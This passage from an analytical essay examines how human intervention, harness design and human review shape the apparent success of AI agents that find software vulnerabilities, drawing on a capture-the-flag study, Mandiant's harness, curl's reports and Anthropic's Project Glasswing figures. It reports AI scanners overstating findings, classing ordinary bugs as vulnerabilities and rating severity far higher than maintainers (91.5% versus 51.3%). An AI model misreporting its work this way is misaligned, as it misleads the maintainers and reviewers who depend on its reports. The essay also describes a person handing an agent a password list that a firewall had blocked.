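| During a run | Diagnose a failure, suggest another approach or supply something the agent can't get | A person does part of the recovering, and the agent may get the credit |
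| After a run | Discard false findings | Failures that the agent mistook for successes disappear from the record |
| Between runs | Improve the harness | Engineers remove the causes of earlier failures before the next run |

Human help directly replaces the agent's own recovery only when it comes during a run. Choosing targets and preparing the environment mostly prevent failures, which in the 30-step illustration lowers f and leaves r unchanged. Discarding false findings changes neither number, but it hides failures from anyone who reads only the published list. Work on the harness usually lowers f too. It can also raise r, for instance by giving the model clearer error messages, but that improvement isn't due to the model alone.

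The choice of targets can make agents look more capable for reasons that have little to do with how well they recover from failed attempts. In October 2026, Help Net Security reported Google's figures on flaws disclosed since January 2025. Half of the flaws that AI had probably found let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes the difference largely to how research programmes scope and deploy agents. The programmes tell agents to examine infrastructure and the places where software guards sensitive privileges, and a flaw there is likely to be serious however easily the agent found it. Google also rated the AI-found flaws as riskier overall, but almost all of that difference is between low and medium risk. It rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk and 58% as medium, compared with 69% and 28% of the others, which leaves about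 3% above medium in both groups.

Work on the harness is harder for outsiders to see, although some companies consider it the most important part. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, writes that its approach to finding flaws "centers on the harness, not the model". It wants to carry hundreds of separate investigations over from one run to the next, so its harness has to store results, remove duplicates and resume interrupted work. DARPA's final banned human help, but the teams were free to improve their harnesses beforehand.

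### What people add when an agent is stuck

Researchers need logs of the same agent with and without help to see what a person contributes during a run. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example from a 24-hour university contest with 17 new puzzles. Players had to exploit a weakness or decode a file to recover a secret string. The researchers also gave the puzzles to four agent harnesses, each paired with three Claude models, and allowed each combination up to three attempts per puzzle. The best combination solved 12 of the 17 and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams.

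Most of the agents' failures had one of two causes. Some agents kept returning to the same wrong idea. Agents using Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the three models, often reread the instructions and began exploring from scratch, in effect restarting within a run and losing what they had learned. Other agents needed something that their tools or machine could not do, and some used the rest of their budget trying to fix a problem outside their control.

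The best agent's developers then had it retry the five puzzles it had failed, this time watching it and stepping in when they thought it necessary. It solved two more and reached 5,700 points, which would have won the contest. The puzzles were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, so the extra 800 must have come from one easy puzzle and one of medium difficulty. The help did not get the agent through any of the hardest puzzles.

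One of the two involved a program that revealed the secret string to anyone who entered the right password. The program needed a graphical display, which the agent's machine didn't have. Working alone, the agent used up its budget trying to make the program start. It solved the puzzle after a person intervened briefly three times, and it did the rest of the work itself. The person told it to stop trying to run the program and read the code instead, supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had prevented it from downloading, and later prompted it to look through more of the code.

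A person made the change of course that recovery requires by telling the agent to read the code. The agent's failure to download the password list, however, is poor evidence that it can't recover, because diagnosing the problem would not have got it through the firewall. If someone had put the list on the machine before the run, nobody reading the transcript would have noticed any help. A person could also have installed a display beforehand, and the agent might then have solved the puzzle without having to recover from anything.

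Two extra successes in five is a small sample, and the developers who gave the hints had an interest in showing that their product works well with people. Tang and colleagues also don't compare the attempts with hints to another attempt without them. But the agent had already failed each puzzle in up to three attempts, with an increasing budget, so the hints seem a more likely explanation than luck.

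People don't always rescue a stuck agent, though. The researchers also examined 2,299 messages from 38 contestants who used a Claude-based assistant during the contest. They typically ran whatever the assistant suggested and sent back the output, with a median delay of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggested commands after reviewing them. The puzzle writer, who read some of the logs, judged that contestants with little expertise got stuck on an invalid idea, just as the agents did. Expert contestants contributed more, such as a theory about the puzzle, a relevant error message or a detail of the environment that the assistant couldn't see.

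Some of the weakest contestants repeatedly asked the assistant to solve an entire puzzle, hoping that one answer would be right. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests in general. Their repeated requests added nothing that could help the assistant recover. So even when a person takes part in a run, that person may not be responsible for the recovery. Determining this requires a log of what the person told the agent and what the agent did next.

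### Mandiant's Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness

In August 2026, Google's security consultancy Mandiant described a harness in which people do several of these jobs. According to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*, an agent first maps the code, works out what kind of software it is and marks parts to skip, such as test files. Before the search begins, a person reviews the resulting threat model, which describes what needs protecting and where an attack might come from.

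Other agents then look for places where outside data enters the program and collect the related code, such as permission checks. They propose possible flaws, and several others assess each one. Mandiant makes these agents' output more random to get a wider range of reasoning. A final agent sorts the proposals into confirmed, disproven and rejected. Mandiant's consultants try to reproduce every confirmed flaw by running proof-of-concept code, and discard any they can't reproduce.

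Mandiant's people also improve the harness between runs. The consultants wrote rules for different programming languages, frameworks and types of flaw, and the agents check their conclusions against these rules. Mandiant built artificial programs with deliberate flaws to measure the harness's performance, because the models may have seen the answers to public test sets during training.

No human step in this account involves rescuing an agent mid-task. This counts in the agents' favour, but the design may not require much recovery, because the harness sets aside a disproven proposal and the account includes no mention of a second attempt.

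#### Twelve CVEs from tens of thousands of findings

Over ten months, the harness produced tens of thousands of findings. Twelve flaws had received entries in CVE, the public catalogue, and Mandiant was disclosing another dozen. These figures don't show that the agents were wrong more than 99.9% of the time, even though the 12 entries would be only 0.06% of the findings if the total were 20,000.

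Much of the work was on companies' private software, where flaws normally get no CVE entry. Tarre (2026), in *Google Cloud unveils AI harness that finds flaws fast*, reports that Mandiant used the harness in security assessments for clients and in investigations after thefts of source code. In one investigation, the harness found more than 100 serious flaws in two days, all verified, which is already over eight times the number of CVEs.

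Several findings may also describe the same flaw, and disclosure takes time. It is unclear at what point the harness counts something as a finding, so the total may include proposals that other agents rejected before any person saw them. In that case, the system caught its own mistakes.

An error rate can't be calculated from Mandiant's published totals, because they leave out how many confirmed findings the consultants tested and how many of those they rejected.

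### curl's experience with AI-written reports

The people who receive vulnerability reports can judge their accuracy without relying on the sender. The maintainers of curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, have been unusually open about the reports they receive. In 2025, worthless AI-written reports became so common that the project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

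Within months, the quality of reports to curl had improved, according to lead developer Daniel Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all involved some use of AI. The project confirmed around 15 to 16% as vulnerabilities, at least as high as in 2024, before the AI reports. More of the remaining reports identified real bugs that were not security problems. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Django, git and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend in what Stenberg called an unscientific poll. Maintainers of Vim and Node.js also supported his account, according to etn.se's *New problem*.

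Better agents probably explain part of this improvement, and better recovery may have contributed. But reporters may also have started checking findings before sending them, or adopted harnesses with validators. The end of the bounty may have put off people who hoped for easy money, although the total number of reports kept rising. A maintainer who receives only the finished report can't tell these explanations apart.

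Stenberg notes that AI-written reports now often include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be a difficult part of a reporter's job. This change is more suggestive of recovery, because an agent that has to make a program fail before it reports a flaw gets clear feedback from each unsuccessful try and probably recovers from some of them. But the agent could also produce the demonstration on its first attempt, or a person could fix a broken one before submitting it.

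#### Forty-five reports in one morning

In late October 2026, curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source projects for flaws. On 5 November it sent the maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
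| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11% of the scanner's reports identified real vulnerabilities, but 91% identified either a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. Stenberg considers the reports good but thinks the scanner classifies bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. In the one completely wrong report, the proposed change would have introduced the flaw that the report described.

The 11% is below curl's average for 2026, but the maintainers had also raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability because the volume of reports was exhausting them. A recipient's confirmed share can therefore fall even if the agents stay the same or improve. The confirmed share also gives every vulnerability equal weight. An Anthropic employee had used OSS Scanner to find a curl flaw that Stenberg calls one of the worst in a long time, but it would count no more than any of the five minor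 ones.

### The confirmed share in Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to secure important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity.

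A public dashboard tracks the open-source work. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

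The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of all candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to the most severe ones. The confirmation rate for the rest could be much lower.

The definition of "confirmed" is also generous, because it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Some of the reports that curl classed as ordinary bugs might have counted as confirmed under this definition, which helps explain how the confirmed share can be above 90% when curl's figure is 11%. Anthropic calls the confirmed count only a proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slow to rise. In June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic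 would not release details. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings they had received. Patching may be slow because the findings are unimportant or, just as plausibly, because the maintainers are overloaded.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and only 202 fixed ones in Anthropic's public ledger in September, which made him doubt the confirmed share. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it replaces it with an edited one. However, Anthropic did lower three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

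Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more persuasive. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity also describes an earlier scan of curl in which Mythos Preview listed five flaws as confirmed. The maintainers accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three as false. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, but Stenberg, who has no such product to promote, gives the same account of the scan.

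Like HackerOne's records, Anthropic's dashboard leaves out runs that reported nothing, so none of these percentages measures recovery. A list of only the confirmed flaws would leave out even more. Suppose one agent submits 53 findings and another submits 500, and both sets contain the same 50 real flaws. After careful review, the published lists would be identical, although the second agent mistook failure for success 450 times. The dashboard is more informative because it shows how many findings the reviewers rejected.

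### Does human checking make a discovery less real?

People who run these programmes can fairly reply that human checking is ordinary in security work. Mandiant's researchers recommend that anyone who builds a similar harness validate the findings by hand. XBOW's staff reviewed its reports before submission, and a Google expert reviewed Big Sleep's. Software projects review human work too. In *ignore the slop* and other posts, Stenberg writes that people approve every change to curl, whether or not AI helped write it, and that refusing to fix a real vulnerability because AI found it would leave users exposed.

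Human checking can provide good evidence that the discoveries are real, since a flaw that a consultant reproduces is as real as one that a person found. Review after a run also doesn't change who deserves credit for what happened during it. If nobody intervened earlier, any recovery in that run was the work of the agent and its harness.

Even if a publication says that experts checked the result, someone may also have intervened earlier. "Human in the loop" can mean a consultant who reads a finished report, a person who tells a stuck agent what to try next, or an operator who approves each new stage of an attack, as in GTG-1002. To assess recovery, readers need to know when each person acted and what the agent had already tried.

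Developers could show where people intervened by publishing the transcript with every human message marked. In the password puzzle, three messages would be marked, and the first would show that the agent kept trying to start a program its machine could not display until a person stopped it.
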